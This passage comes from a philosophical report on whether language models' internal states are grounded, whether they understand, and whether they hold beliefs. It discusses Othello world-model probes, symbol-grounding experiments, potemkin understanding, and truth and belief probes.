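Li and colleagues adjusted the activations step by step until their probe gave the desired answer, while Nanda and colleagues only added a vector for "mine", "yours" or "empty". The scoring also helps detect some side effects. If the intervention had disturbed the network's representation of the rest of the board, the network would have predicted wrong moves elsewhere, raising the error counts.

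Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, extended the work to seven language models, including versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. They report that an unsupervised method recovered the board with up to 99 percent accuracy and that the models' board features were very similar. They consider this much stronger evidence than the earlier studies provided. The results make it less likely that the original finding was peculiar to one network but, as with other cases of convergence, the similarity does not establish what the features are about.

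### What the Othello states are about

The results clearly satisfy Harding's criteria of information and use. They partly satisfy the criterion of misrepresentation, because after an intervention the network's internal state misrepresents the actual game and the network chooses moves that are illegal in it. But the researchers created those errors. A direct test would be to take the rare cases in which the network makes an illegal move without intervention, correct its record of the board, and see whether it then chooses a legal move.

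Teleosemantics also supports the idea that the states are about positions. Training rewarded predicting legal moves, and a record of who owns each disc leads to legal moves only if it is correct. On Millikan's theory, a state would mean "this disc is mine" because that had to be true for later layers to use the state successfully. Shea's theory gives a similar result, because feedback stabilized the state's role in those successes.

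The most obvious rival interpretation is that the states are about the list of moves. The moves determine the position, so whenever a disc is "mine", some complicated fact about the list is also true. Because each list leads to only one position, ordinary inputs can't separate the two interpretations, but interventions can help. Li and colleagues also edited the network's states to match positions that no legal game could reach, and the network predicted moves that would be legal there. This would be surprising if the states recorded only facts about lists of moves, because no legal list leads to such a position.

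But a program generated the games, so there were no physical boards or discs for the network's states to be about. At most, the states represent positions in an abstract game, and those positions are nothing more than what the rules and moves determine. Othello is therefore a good demonstration that predicting tokens can lead a network to infer a latent variable, a quantity it never receives directly. It is weaker evidence that a network can refer to horses, which exist whether or not anyone writes about them.

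The experiments also give a reason for caution about inferring such a model from accurate predictions. Nanda and colleagues compared the layer at which the network first had the whole board right with the layer at which it first had all the legal moves right. If the network always worked out the moves from the board, it should get the board right first. From about the middle of the game, it often had the moves right before the board, and this became more common as the game went on.

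Nanda and colleagues suggest that a shortcut may be enough late in the game, when few squares are empty and most of them are legal moves. If five squares are empty and four are legal, choosing an empty square at random is right 80 percent of the time. The network already identifies empty squares with 98.9 percent accuracy after the attention step of its first layer. Its late moves alone would therefore be little evidence that it tracked who owned the discs. Yet changing the board state at that stage still changed the predicted moves, with an average of only 0.11 errors. The network seems to have several ways of reaching an answer, so anyone using a theory that assigns content based on successful behavior has to find out which of them produced that behavior.

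### Dates, places and colors

Williams describes a 2023 study of how language models represent real places and events, which exist outside the text. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark used linear probes on Llama 2 and Pythia models. The probes could predict when an event had happened or where a landmark was from the activations its name produced. Activity along certain directions also followed the chronological order of events.

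Mostafa Abdou and colleagues found something similar for colors in 2021. They gave color words to three older language models and compared the resulting activations with a standard coordinate system for perceived color. Words for similar colors tended to produce similar activations, and the match was modest but statistically significant.

These results show that the activations carry information about places, dates and colors. That would be enough for the activations to have content on a theory that requires only information or structural correspondence. Williams also requires that the models exploit the correspondence, which these results do not show.

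A probe that recovers cities' locations from a model's states may be detecting only patterns of word use. People often mention neighboring cities together, so a model that tracked only which names occur in similar texts would also place those cities close together. Simple word vectors record only these patterns, yet they still carry information about hot and cold.

Armstrong's approach suggests looking for the geographical equivalent of a white cat, a case where distance on the map and patterns of word use lead to different predictions. For example, English texts may well mention Sydney with London more often than with Jakarta, although Jakarta is much closer to Sydney. If a network's states matched distance on the map rather than word use in many such cases, that would be evidence that they represent geography. The intervention by Yida Chen and colleagues, described earlier, is evidence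 that models use the information about location, but it doesn't rule out that the states represent patterns of word use.

### Linking words to scenes

Other researchers have looked for the mechanism that connects a word to the situation in which someone says it. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, trained small networks on transcripts of conversations with young children. The transcripts contain speech and notes about the scene, for example that a child takes a book from her mother. Wu and colleagues gave each word two unrelated tokens, one for the notes and one for speech, so the network had to learn that "book" in a note was connected to "book" in speech.

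They tested 100 common nouns. A typical test began with a note that a child had asked for a new book, followed by the child saying "I love this". They measured how strongly the network expected the spoken word "book" next, then replaced "book" in the note with each of the other 99 nouns and measured again. The average difference is what they call the grounding information gain:

gain = average of log [ *P*(word | matching note) / *P*(word | other note) ]

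For example, if a matching note raised the probability of "book" from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10, the gain for that comparison would be log 10.

The gain rose during training in transformers, the kind of network described in the first section, and in Mamba-2, a newer design. It hardly rose in LSTMs, an older kind of network that compresses the preceding text into a running summary and cannot look up an earlier word directly. So the result depended on the network's design as well as the data.

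In 12-layer transformers, the connection between the two tokens was strongest in layers 7 to 9. Each layer's attention mechanism has several parts called heads. Wu and colleagues identified "aggregate" heads, which carry information from the word in the note to the point just before the spoken word. In earlier layers, they also identified "gather" heads, which carry information to the word in the note from the words before it.

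To test whether the network used these heads, Wu and colleagues switched them off and measured the effect on surprisal (−log *P*), which is higher when the network assigns the correct word a lower probability. At the last stage of training in their table, surprisal was 4.77 with all heads working. It rose to 5.62 when they switched off the aggregate heads, but was 4.76 when they switched off the same number of randomly chosen heads. Switching off the gather heads did not raise it.

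These networks received only words about a scene. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment can naturally be viewed as a study of how a model binds symbols to one another, which this report calls relational grounding. The experiment shows how a network connects one kind of token to another, but not how either kind connects to an actual book.

A second experiment used photographs and conversations about them. The photographs passed through a vision network trained only on images, so no captions could have shaped its output. Wu and colleagues created the mismatched condition by using an image generator to replace the relevant object in the photograph. The gain was smaller but still rose during training. Switching off the aggregate heads raised surprisal from 7.69 to 8.96, while switching off random heads raised it to 8.11.

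The photographs make this better evidence of a connection to the world. A book caused the pattern of light that the camera recorded, and that pattern makes the network more likely to produce "book". A causal theory could therefore count the network's state as being about books. But the state could equally be about things that look like books, or about a pattern in the image. The experiment did not include convincing fake books, which might have helped distinguish these possibilities. Teleosemantics doesn't settle the question either, as with the plastic fly, because people would probably have called a convincing fake a book too.

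Wu and colleagues also argue that the networks learned more than how often tokens occur together. Early in training, the gain for a word depended heavily on how often its two tokens had appeared in the same stretch of text. Later this relationship weakened, although the gain kept growing. This rules out the simplest explanation, that the gain just reflects those counts, but the networks could still have learned from co-occurrence, because once a network has seen every pair often enough, further differences in frequency may have little effect.

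### Finding the vehicle in larger models

These methods are harder to apply to large models. Wu and colleagues found many heads with the aggregate pattern in LLaVA-1.5-7B, a full-size model that takes images and text. However, they describe systematic tests at that scale as an open challenge. The model divides each image into many tokens, and information about an object may be in tokens for other parts of the picture. Its image vectors also come from a network that learned from captions, so they already contain information about language.

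Researchers also have to decide what to test. Williams and colleagues point out that people who study networks' internals use the word "feature" both for an internal component and for the property it responds to, which confuses the vehicle with its content. In early image networks, single neurons seemed to respond to attributes such as red or a vertical edge. Many researchers now think that in larger models each feature is a direction in the activations, spread over many neurons, and that each neuron takes part in many features.

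One tool for finding such directions is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large set of components, only a few of which are active at a time. The components it finds depend on the settings the experimenter chooses. It might find a single component for gold under one setting, and separate components for gold jewelry and gold mining under another. Researchers call this feature splitting, and they have no principled way to decide which set of components is correct.

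Williams and colleagues doubt that there has to be one correct set of components. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules without asking which is the true level, and different ways of dividing up a network may be useful for different purposes. This seems right, and it need not make content depend on an interpreter. The researcher chooses which component to study, but not what happens when she changes it or what part it played in training. For example, she can change the component for gold jewelry and see whether the model's answers about mining change too, and the result does not depend on what she calls the component.

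## What grounding contributes to understanding

Showing that some component of a language model is about gold would leave open whether the model understands what gold is. For the 2022 survey *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Julian Michael and colleagues asked 480 researchers in natural language processing whether a model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language "in some non-trivial sense". About half (51 percent) agreed. For models that also learn from sources such as images or a robot's sensors, 67 percent agreed, so contact with the world seems to have made the difference for some respondents. The survey let each respondent decide what "understand" meant, and it is now mainly of historical interest because it came before ChatGPT.

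"Understanding" has at least four meanings in this debate, and grounding contributes something different to each. To understand can mean to have states with content, to be able to use a concept correctly in new cases, to grasp how things depend on one another, or to have a conscious sense of what words mean.

### Content and ability

A thermostat's metal strip bends with the temperature, and manufacturers kept the design for that reason. The strip therefore arguably meets Coelho Mollo and Millière's two conditions for referring to temperature. If content were enough for understanding, the thermostat would understand temperature, but it can only use its state to switch a boiler on and off, and it knows nothing else about heat, such as that heat melts butter. This suggests that grounding is enough for content, but that content is not enough for understanding. A state can also have content without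 a referent, as people's beliefs about Poseidon did.

A physics student can have far better grounding than the thermostat and still not understand her subject. Suppose she has memorized that a dropped stone falls ½*gt*² meters in *t* seconds, with *g* equal to 9.8, and correctly calculates that it falls 19.6 meters in two seconds. When asked how far it would fall in the same time on the Moon, where gravity is about a sixth as strong, she answers 19.6 again. She can recognize stones, drop them and time their fall, and her word "gravity" refers to gravity. But she can't adapt the formula, so grounding is not sufficient for understanding as ability.

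Sensorimotor grounding is necessary for some uses of a word but apparently not for others. Nobody can pick the ripe apples out of a crate without some way of detecting ripeness, but people born blind can discuss colors they cannot sort. Language models likewise give sensible advice about cooking apples.

The philosophers Robert Brandom and Philipp Koralus think that mastery of this kind is all there is to understanding, or all that is worth caring about. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, disagree. They consider competence a property of behavior and understanding a property of how a mind is organized. On their hypothesis, people developed the concept of understanding as a quick way to identify others who will remain competent in unfamiliar conditions. For example, a patient cannot watch a surgeon perform a thousand operations, but she can gauge his understanding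 by asking him what might go wrong and why.

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described an imaginary machine that converses intelligently by looking up every reply in a gigantic table. If understanding requires only competence, the machine understands the conversation, but most people would say it understands nothing. The example suggests that "understanding" and "competence" have different meanings. It doesn't show that a real system could be this competent without a suitable internal organization, because there are far too many possible conversations for such a table to exist.

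### Grasping how things depend on one another

Queloz and Beckmann compare the astronomer Johannes Kepler with an imaginary stenographer, both working from Tycho Brahe's two decades of planetary observations. The stenographer copies the observations in shorthand into a much shorter book, while Kepler reduces them to three laws. Both compress the data, but only Kepler's version advances understanding. They conclude that understanding a subject means having a mental model of its structure that allows prediction. Compression follows because nobody needs to store what they can predict. They therefore reject the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's view that understanding simply is compression.

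Mathematicians have this kind of grasp of things that nobody can perceive. If there were a largest prime number, *p*, we could multiply all the primes up to *p* and add 1. None of those primes would divide the result evenly, so it would have a prime factor larger than *p*, which is a contradiction. A mathematician who follows this proof understands the phrase "the largest prime number" well enough to show that it refers to nothing.

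Harnad could answer that she first learned words like "number" by counting things. This is a plausible account of how people learn arithmetic. But numbers have no location and cause nothing, so a theory that requires a causal link to the referent cannot easily explain how counting apples connects anyone to numbers. The philosopher Paul Benacerraf made this problem famous in 1973. One response is that mathematics is only about structure, in which case getting the structure right may be enough for understanding.

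It is not enough for the physical world. A weight on a spring and the electric charge in a simple circuit obey equations of the same form:

*mx*″ = −*kx*  and  *Lq*″ = −*q*/*C*

The first equation describes a mass *m* at position *x* on a spring of stiffness *k*, and the second describes a charge *q* in a circuit with a coil of inductance *L* and a capacitor of capacitance *C*. The two marks stand for acceleration, or its equivalent for charge. In both systems, quadrupling *m* or *L* doubles the time each oscillation takes. Someone could learn this whole pattern with letters that referred to nothing, and she would understand neither springs nor circuits. If her letters referred to weights and springs, the same grasp of the pattern would be an understanding of springs. Grounding gives her understanding its subject matter, so it is necessary for understanding physical things in this sense,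 though the student's case shows that it is not sufficient.

### Whether meaning requires consciousness

Searle thinks that only a system capable of consciousness can have meaning of its own. He allows that a sleeping woman still believes that Paris is in France, but he holds that her belief has content only because she could become conscious of it. In a 1990 argument, he pointed out that thoughts present things under particular aspects. For example, a man who doesn't know that water is H2O can want water without wanting H2O. Searle claimed that facts about behavior and neurons never fully determine the aspect, whereas conscious thought does. He concluded that an unconscious state can have an aspect only by being the kind of state that could become conscious.

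Other philosophers, including Terence Horgan and John Tienson, go further and treat conscious experience as the source of content. Galen Strawson gave an example that supports part of this view. A Frenchman and an Englishman who knows no French listen to the same news broadcast in French. They hear the same sounds, but only the Frenchman experiences them as meaning something. If experience gives thoughts their content, Swampman could also have thoughts as soon as he appeared, provided he was conscious.

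Those who think content does not depend on consciousness reply that a man who wants water and a man who wants H2O draw different inferences and behave differently when they read a chemist's label, so an inferential role theorist can distinguish their desires without mentioning consciousness. Vision scientists also explain illusions by saying that early stages of visual processing represent an edge where there is none, although nobody can become conscious of those stages. Searle has to say that such states only behave *as if* they had content, which is consistent but gives up an explanation that works well.

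Twin Earth raises another difficulty for the experiential view. The Earthman and his double have the same experiences when they think about the liquid in their lakes, yet they refer to different liquids. Defenders can answer that experience determines only how the world seems to someone, and that surroundings determine what the person refers to, but this concedes that experience alone does not provide referential grounding.

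The feeling of understanding is also a poor guide to ability. Ludwig Wittgenstein described pupils who suddenly feel that they know how to continue a series of numbers, but a pupil with this feeling may still get the next number wrong. The feeling does not require grounding, since a person can feel in a dream that a nonsensical sentence is profound. Grounding does not seem to produce the feeling either, since a thermostat's states are connected to the temperature but it presumably feels nothing.

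Strawson's example is good evidence that people consciously experience meaning, but it does not show that meaning comes from this experience. The replies seem stronger for simple perceptual contents than for human thought, where content and experience are harder to separate. If Searle is right, a test of a language model's abilities could show that the model understands anything only if it also showed that the model could be conscious.

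### Models that define a concept and misapply it

Ability is easier to test than understanding. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) recall that René Descartes considered the flexible use of words the only reliable outward sign of thought. Alan Turing also used conversation to compare machines with people. But users of the 1960s chatbot ELIZA credited it with understanding because of superficial cues, and Freire and colleagues warn that better performance might only strengthen this illusion.

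*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains why an exam that works for people may not work for a model. People misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions are enough to expose the mistake. The paper defines a keystone as a minimal set of questions such that any person who answers them all correctly must understand the concept. A model might misunderstand the concept in a way that no person does and still answer every keystone question correctly. The paper calls this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of legend.

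"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" used definitions as an initial test of understanding, testing seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 percent of the time. Each model then had to use the concepts it had defined correctly by classifying examples, producing new ones and editing existing ones. GPT-4o, for example, explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly but filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, then recognized that it didn't.

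| Task | Reported failure rate | Share of answers wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying examples | 0.55 | about 27 percent |
| Producing examples | 0.40 | 40 percent |
| Editing examples | 0.40 | 40 percent |

The two columns differ for classification because Mancoridis and colleagues doubled that error rate, so that guessing would score 1.

These are high error rates for systems that can state the definitions. However, the study did not give people the same tasks. Mancoridis and colleagues offer examples of mistakes that no one who understood the concept would make, but these don't show how often people who can define "Pareto optimality" misapply it. Their formal definition is also very strict, since a single wrong answer means that *f* differs from *f*\*. People sometimes add wrongly by accident even though they understand addition.

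A follow-up analysis is just as strict. It required models to define a concept and classify some examples correctly, then counted the concept as understood only if the model got ten more questions right. Even a model that was right 90 percent of the time would get all ten right only about 35 percent of the time.

In another test, models produced an example or a non-example of a concept, then said in a separate query which it was. Inconsistency ranged from 0.03 for o3-mini to 0.64 for GPT-4o, on a scale where 1 is no better than chance. Models also wrote and answered new questions, then graded their own answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, and later graded this correct answer as wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues count such cases because a disagreement means the model made an error in either the answer or the grading.

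A lack of grounding probably doesn't explain most of these failures. It might explain the bad rhyme, because rhyme depends on sound and a text model receives only tokens. But the models also failed at game theory, and people don't learn concepts like dominant strategy through their senses. The models resemble the physics student more than the learner with the Chinese/Chinese dictionary.

### Whether the failures persist

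All seven models date from 2025 or earlier. The closest test of newer models used a different task. In *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026) asked five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, to judge definitions from an international standard. They used 4,618 correct definitions and a subtly falsified version of each, made by deleting a phrase or replacing key words. All five models were much better at spotting falsified definitions than at accepting correct ones, the opposite of what the researchers expected. Most of the models looked for reasons to object, while Opus 4.6 tended to notice problems and accept the definition anyway.

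This is evidence that the newer models are unreliable judges of definitions, but some of their objections may have been reasonable. The standard defines a hyperparameter as a variable that sets the structure of a neural network and how it is trained. Many machine learning researchers also use the word for other kinds of model, so an expert could call that definition too narrow. Ejaz and colleagues would have counted that objection as an error.

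*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) also reports a gap between knowing something and using it. The researchers gave models short stories, such as one in which a shopper picks up a sealed carton of milk that has gone sour, and asked what the character knew, then what the character would do. Llama-3.1-8B identified the characters' mental states 99.4 percent of the time but predicted their behavior correctly only 28.9 percent of the time.

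Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would have scored about 50 percent. A score this far below chance suggests that something biased the model toward the wrong answer, perhaps the facts that the reader knows and the character doesn't. Reminding the model of the character's mental state raised its score to 63.2 percent, so at least some of its errors came from not using information that it could state when asked. But Saxena and colleagues tested only small models, the largest with 20 billion parameters. Neither study shows whether the strongest models of late 2026 still define concepts correctly but misapply them as often as the 2025 results suggest.

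### Signs of understanding inside a network

A model's answers alone don't settle whether it understands, so in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) look for evidence inside networks. They distinguish three levels of understanding. A model has conceptual understanding if it connects different appearances of the same thing, state-of-the-world understanding if it connects facts and keeps track of changes, and principled understanding if it finds a rule that unifies many facts.

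Their main example of conceptual understanding is a component that researchers at Anthropic found in Claude 3 Sonnet. It responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, to indirect descriptions and to photographs, and its strongest responses occurred only when the bridge was present. When the researchers fixed its activity at ten times its normal maximum, the model wrote that it was the bridge. This shows that the component affects what the model writes, although such an extreme setting reveals less about its normal role. For state-of-the-world understanding, they rely mainly on the network that learned to track an Othello board.

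The best case for principled understanding is a small network that Neel Nanda and colleagues trained in 2023 to add numbers on a "clock" with 113 positions. On this clock 55 + 71 is 13, because 126 is 13 more than 113. At first the network memorized the sums in its training data and failed on others. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on new sums rose to almost 100 percent. The researchers found that it had learned to turn numbers into angles and add the angles. To add *a* and *b*, it in effect gives each possible answer *c* a score of roughly

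score(*c*) = sum over five values of *k* of cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113)

Every cosine equals 1 for the correct answer, 13. For 14, the cosine is 0.998 if *k* is 1 but only 0.44 if *k* is 20. Small values of *k* barely separate neighboring answers, and large values also give high scores to some distant answers, but only the correct answer scores 1 for every *k*.

The network has learned how the sum depends on both numbers, which a memorized table would not capture. But it would fail on a clock with 114 positions, much as the student can handle any number of seconds on Earth but not on the Moon. Beckmann and Queloz call this crystallized understanding and distinguish it from the fluid ability to find a new rule during a task.

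The main test of the fluid ability is ARC, a collection of puzzles that each show a few pairs of inputs and outputs. The solver has to infer the rule that turns each input into its output, then apply it to a new input. Beckmann and Queloz wrote that people found these puzzles intuitive, while language models of the time typically had more trouble with them.

### What good performance shows

Beckmann and Queloz describe language models as a "motley mix" of mechanisms. To add 36 and 59, for example, Claude 3.5 estimates the sum along one path, works out the last digit along others, and combines the results to get 95. Some mechanisms work much better than others. Researchers have found one that correctly processes an argument's logical form, but mechanisms that respond to the argument's content can overwhelm it. As a result, a model is less likely to accept a valid argument if its premises are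 absurd.

Beckmann and Queloz infer that one cannot tell from even broad success whether a model relies on unifying principles or on many shallow shortcuts. This is right about tests that shortcuts can pass, but some tests rule out particular shortcuts, and more varied tests rule out more of them. A network could memorize all 12,769 pairs of numbers on the clock, but there are nearly 10⁴⁰ pairs of twenty-digit numbers, so a model that reliably adds these without help must be calculating.

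A high score is good evidence that a model will do well on similar questions. How well it predicts success on different questions depends on which shortcuts the test excludes and whether models fail in the ways that people do. The score also doesn't establish what the model's states are about. A model that had learned only the equation that the spring and the circuit share could answer every question about timing correctly, but its answers would not make its symbols refer to springs.

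## Whether an AI system has beliefs

A network can have a state that refers to something without believing anything about it. The component for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet may be about the bridge, but a bridge can't be true or false. A belief requires a proposition, such as that the bridge is red, and believing is only one of several attitudes a system can have toward a proposition.

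Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, notes that an AI system might believe that banks often deny loans to members of a certain group, or might have this as a goal. The proposition is the same, but the goal is much more worrying. Williams and colleagues contrast believing that a house is on fire with intending to make it so. A woman who believes it takes it to be true, so she is wrong if the smoke is coming from a neighbor's barbecue. If she also believes that her son is asleep upstairs, she will infer that he is in danger and, because she wants him to be safe, run up to wake him. An arsonist's intention has the same content, but it does not involve taking the house to be on fire already, and it does not lead to the same inference or action.

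A belief is a state that its owner holds as true, combines with other beliefs and acts on. The state of a thermostat's metal strip guides what the thermostat does, but the thermostat doesn't combine it with other states. The Othello network's record of a disc is closer to a belief, because the network combines it with its records of other discs to work out the legal moves.

Most of a person's beliefs are inactive at any given time. Someone who is asleep still believes that Paris is the capital of France. Chalmers suggests that in a neural network, the parameters would store inactive beliefs, while the activations would contain the network's current judgments.

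### What theories of belief require of a machine

Representationalists think that a belief is an internal state with the right content and the right effects. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, cite Fodor's version, which requires states that can be true or false, that cause things, and that largely fit the generalizations of everyday psychology. One is that people do what they believe will get them what they want. Finding out whether a machine has beliefs in this sense requires looking inside it.

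Dispositionalists look at what a system would do in various circumstances. According to the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, believing something means being disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if it and one's other beliefs were true. Someone who wants to stay dry and believes that it is raining is disposed to take an umbrella. Stalnaker also defines desire in terms of belief, so an observer has to work out both together. Eric Schwitzgebel also counts dispositions to have conscious experiences. On his view, a machine that behaved like a believer but was not conscious would be a borderline case.

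Interpretationists such as Davidson and Dennett hold that a system has beliefs if ascribing them makes rational sense of its behavior. This seems to imply that a thermometer has beliefs, so Dennett adds that ascribing beliefs must explain the system better than treating it as a physical object or artifact does.

These theories can disagree about the same machine. An interpretationist who considers only behavior might say that Block's imaginary machine, which looks up every reply in a gigantic table, has beliefs. A representationalist would deny this, because no state inside the machine combines with any other. Some philosophers hold that whatever cognitive science discovers about human beliefs is part of what a belief is. On this view, language models probably don't have beliefs, but neither would intelligent aliens with different brains, which is a good reason to reject it.

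### Four standards for a belief-like state

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, the philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein propose looking inside language models, because the usual ways of finding out what people believe work badly on them. An economist can pay people for accurate forecasts, for example, but a language model can't receive the money. Herrmann and Levinstein look for an internal state that marks sentences as true or false and that the model uses in deciding what to write. They propose four standards, which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

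- **Accuracy:** The state should usually be right about things the model can be expected to know, such as that Paris is the capital of France. True beliefs are supposed to help explain why the model performs well. Researchers can test this only on settled questions, so "Keynesian economics is broadly correct" is no use.
- **Coherence:** If the state marks "Paris is in France" as true, it should mark "Paris is not in France" as false. It should treat "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" alike. It should also extend to combinations, such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author".
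- **Uniformity:** The same method of reading the state should work for every subject. Suppose a high value meant "true" for sentences about cities but "false" for sentences about plants. A researcher who had learned to read the state from sentences about cities would then get every plant wrong.
- **Use:** The model should rely on the state as people rely on beliefs. Suppose a user who is going out in the rain can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple, and the model recommends the umbrella. A researcher then shifts the model's state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" toward "false". If the model now recommends the newspaper, this is evidence that it was using the state.

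Use is the hardest standard to test, because the effect of a belief depends on what the system is trying to do. A liar and an honest speaker can both use the same true belief, but they will write different things. Uniformity seems less essential than the other standards. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that they require it for practical reasons and that a model could track the truth piecemeal. A person's beliefs about faces and about arithmetic would still be beliefs even if the brain stored them quite differently.

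### Truth, common opinion and what a speaker would say

In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes to tell from a model's activations whether a sentence was true. Their paper's title claimed that a model's internal state "knows when it's lying". The probes were very accurate on their data, but Herrmann and Levinstein noticed that the data contained no sentences with "not". When they added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80 percent to between 40 and 60 percent, about as accurate as guessing, even after the probes had been trained on other negated sentences. The probes had apparently learned to detect something that matched truth only in simple positive sentences, perhaps how well the words go together.

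Collin Burns and colleagues used coherence instead of labeled examples. Roughly, they searched the activations for a pattern that classifies a sentence and its negation in opposite ways. Herrmann and Levinstein found that this method was fragile too, and explain that many properties besides truth are coherent. For example, in a novel in which Germany won the Second World War, "Germany won the war" is true and "Germany did not win the war" is false, so a pattern that tracks truth in the novel would pass the test as easily as one that tracks actual truth.

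The main rivals to truth are what people commonly assert and what the speaker in the text would say. A language model has good reason to track both, because both help it predict text. A popular misconception and a work of fiction can separate them from truth:

| Sentence and setting | True? | Commonly asserted? | Would the speaker say it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris is the capital of France", in an encyclopedia | yes | yes | yes |
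| "People use only ten percent of their brains", in a neuroscientist's lecture | no | yes | no |
| The same sentence, in a self-help book that repeats the myth | no | yes | yes |
| "Germany won the Second World War", spoken by a character in the novel | no | no | yes |

The sentence about Paris can't distinguish the three candidates, and most sentences researchers use to train truth probes resemble it. Adding negations doesn't help much, because people rarely assert that Paris is not the capital of France. The other three settings distinguish the candidates, as long as the model has learned the facts.

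If the model itself believes the myth about brains, its belief will look just like a record of common opinion. To distinguish the two, a researcher could give the model good evidence against the myth, such as a summary of brain-scanning studies. A belief should change in response to this evidence, but a record of common opinion should not, because most people will go on saying what they said before.

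A model with a state that tracks what the speaker would say could also have a separate state that tracks the truth, just as novelists keep track of what their characters would say and have beliefs of their own. But the first state makes the standard of use harder to apply, because in a model trained only to predict text, the truth affects the output only when it affects what the speaker would say.

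According to Williams and colleagues, criticism of these probes influenced later experiments. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark built more varied sets of sentences and measured how changing the activations that seemed to mark truth affected the probabilities a model gave to the words "True" and "False". This tests whether the model uses those activations, as well as how accurately they mark truth. However, Herrmann and Levinstein report that the direction that marked truth seemed to differ even between positive and negated sentences about cities. This is some evidence that models don't represent truth uniformly across different kinds of sentences, and one of Marks and Tegmark's hypotheses was that models have no single feature for truth.

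### Whether a single belief predicts many choices

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) tests something closer to the interpretationist's idea of belief. If a model believes that a patient probably has kidney disease, that belief should show in its probability estimate, in whether it recommends a test and in the bets it accepts. Smolin and Wilder therefore ask whether one number, inferred from some of a model's answers, can predict its other answers.

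Smolin and Wilder gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas. The models judged whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result. Smolin and Wilder used 16 separate prompts for every case. In three they asked how likely the event was, and in the other 13 they asked for a yes-or-no decision.

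Twelve of the decisions came in matching sets of three. For example, in one prompt the model had to recommend screening if the probability of disease was at least a third. In another, it could take a bet that gained two points if the patient had the disease and lost one point otherwise. Someone who thinks the probability is *p* expects to gain 2*p* − (1 − *p*) points from this bet, which is positive when *p* is above a third. In the third prompt, missing a case was twice as bad as screening a healthy patient, which implies the same threshold.

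Smolin and Wilder represented the model's degree of belief as a latent variable *z* between 0 and 1. They assumed that the probability *q* of a "yes" decision depended on it as follows:

log [*q*/(1 − *q*)] = *a* + *b* log [*z*/(1 − *z*)]

Here *b* is positive, so a higher degree of belief always makes "yes" more likely. They estimated *a* and *b* for each prompt from one set of cases. In new cases, they inferred *z* from the three likelihood answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then did the reverse.

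For the most capable models, the predictions ordered between 80 and 95 percent of pairs of cases correctly, compared with 50 percent for guessing, and explained roughly 60 to 90 percent of the variation in the answers. Predictions for weaker models were much less accurate. Predictions for the best models stayed accurate for an area and a type of decision that Smolin and Wilder had left out when they estimated the formula. Allowing two latent numbers for each case instead of one made no detectable difference.

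For the best models, the answer to one question about probability had over 90 percent of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. Weaker models were less consistent. They often required a higher probability to say "yes" when the prompt described a bet than they did for other prompts that implied the same threshold.

These results are good evidence that attributing beliefs to strong models helps predict what they will do, at least in one-off decisions like these. A medical risk calculator attached to a decision rule could do as well on the kidney cases, but it could not also play Werewolf. Smolin and Wilder accept that a skeptic could agree with all their results and still deny that the models believe anything. The experiment also doesn't distinguish truth from other things *z* might track. A model that answered every prompt by predicting what a competent doctor would say would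 be just as consistent, and *z* would then measure the imagined doctor's confidence.

### Reading beliefs from a network's internals

Chalmers proposes that researchers try to build a "thought log", a running list of an AI system's propositional attitudes. A chess system's log might record that the system has the goal of winning, that it judges with 80 percent confidence that moving its queen to f8 will win, and that it therefore aims to make that move. The idea builds on a problem David Lewis posed in 1974, in which someone knows every physical fact about a man called Karl and must work out what he believes, wants and means. Nobody knows that much about a human brain, but researchers can record nearly everything an artificial network computes.

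Chalmers allows a log to contain "generalized" attitudes that don't require a mind, so that even a thermostat could have the goal of reaching 70 degrees. This lets researchers start without settling whether AI systems have minds. A complete log may be impossible, since anyone who believes that it is raining is arguably also committed to "it is raining or the Moon is made of cheese" and endless other claims like it. A useful log would have to select the attitudes that matter most. Chalmers expects the work to take decades.

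Current methods find only some of what a log of a model's beliefs would need. In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues located activations that were important when a model answered that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, and edited the model to answer "Rome". It then generated advice to fly to Rome to see the tower. But Chalmers notes that when given the prompt "Rome has a tower called", the edited model did not continue with "the Eiffel Tower". A person who believed the tower was in Rome would make both connections, so the edit seems to have changed something less coherent than a belief.

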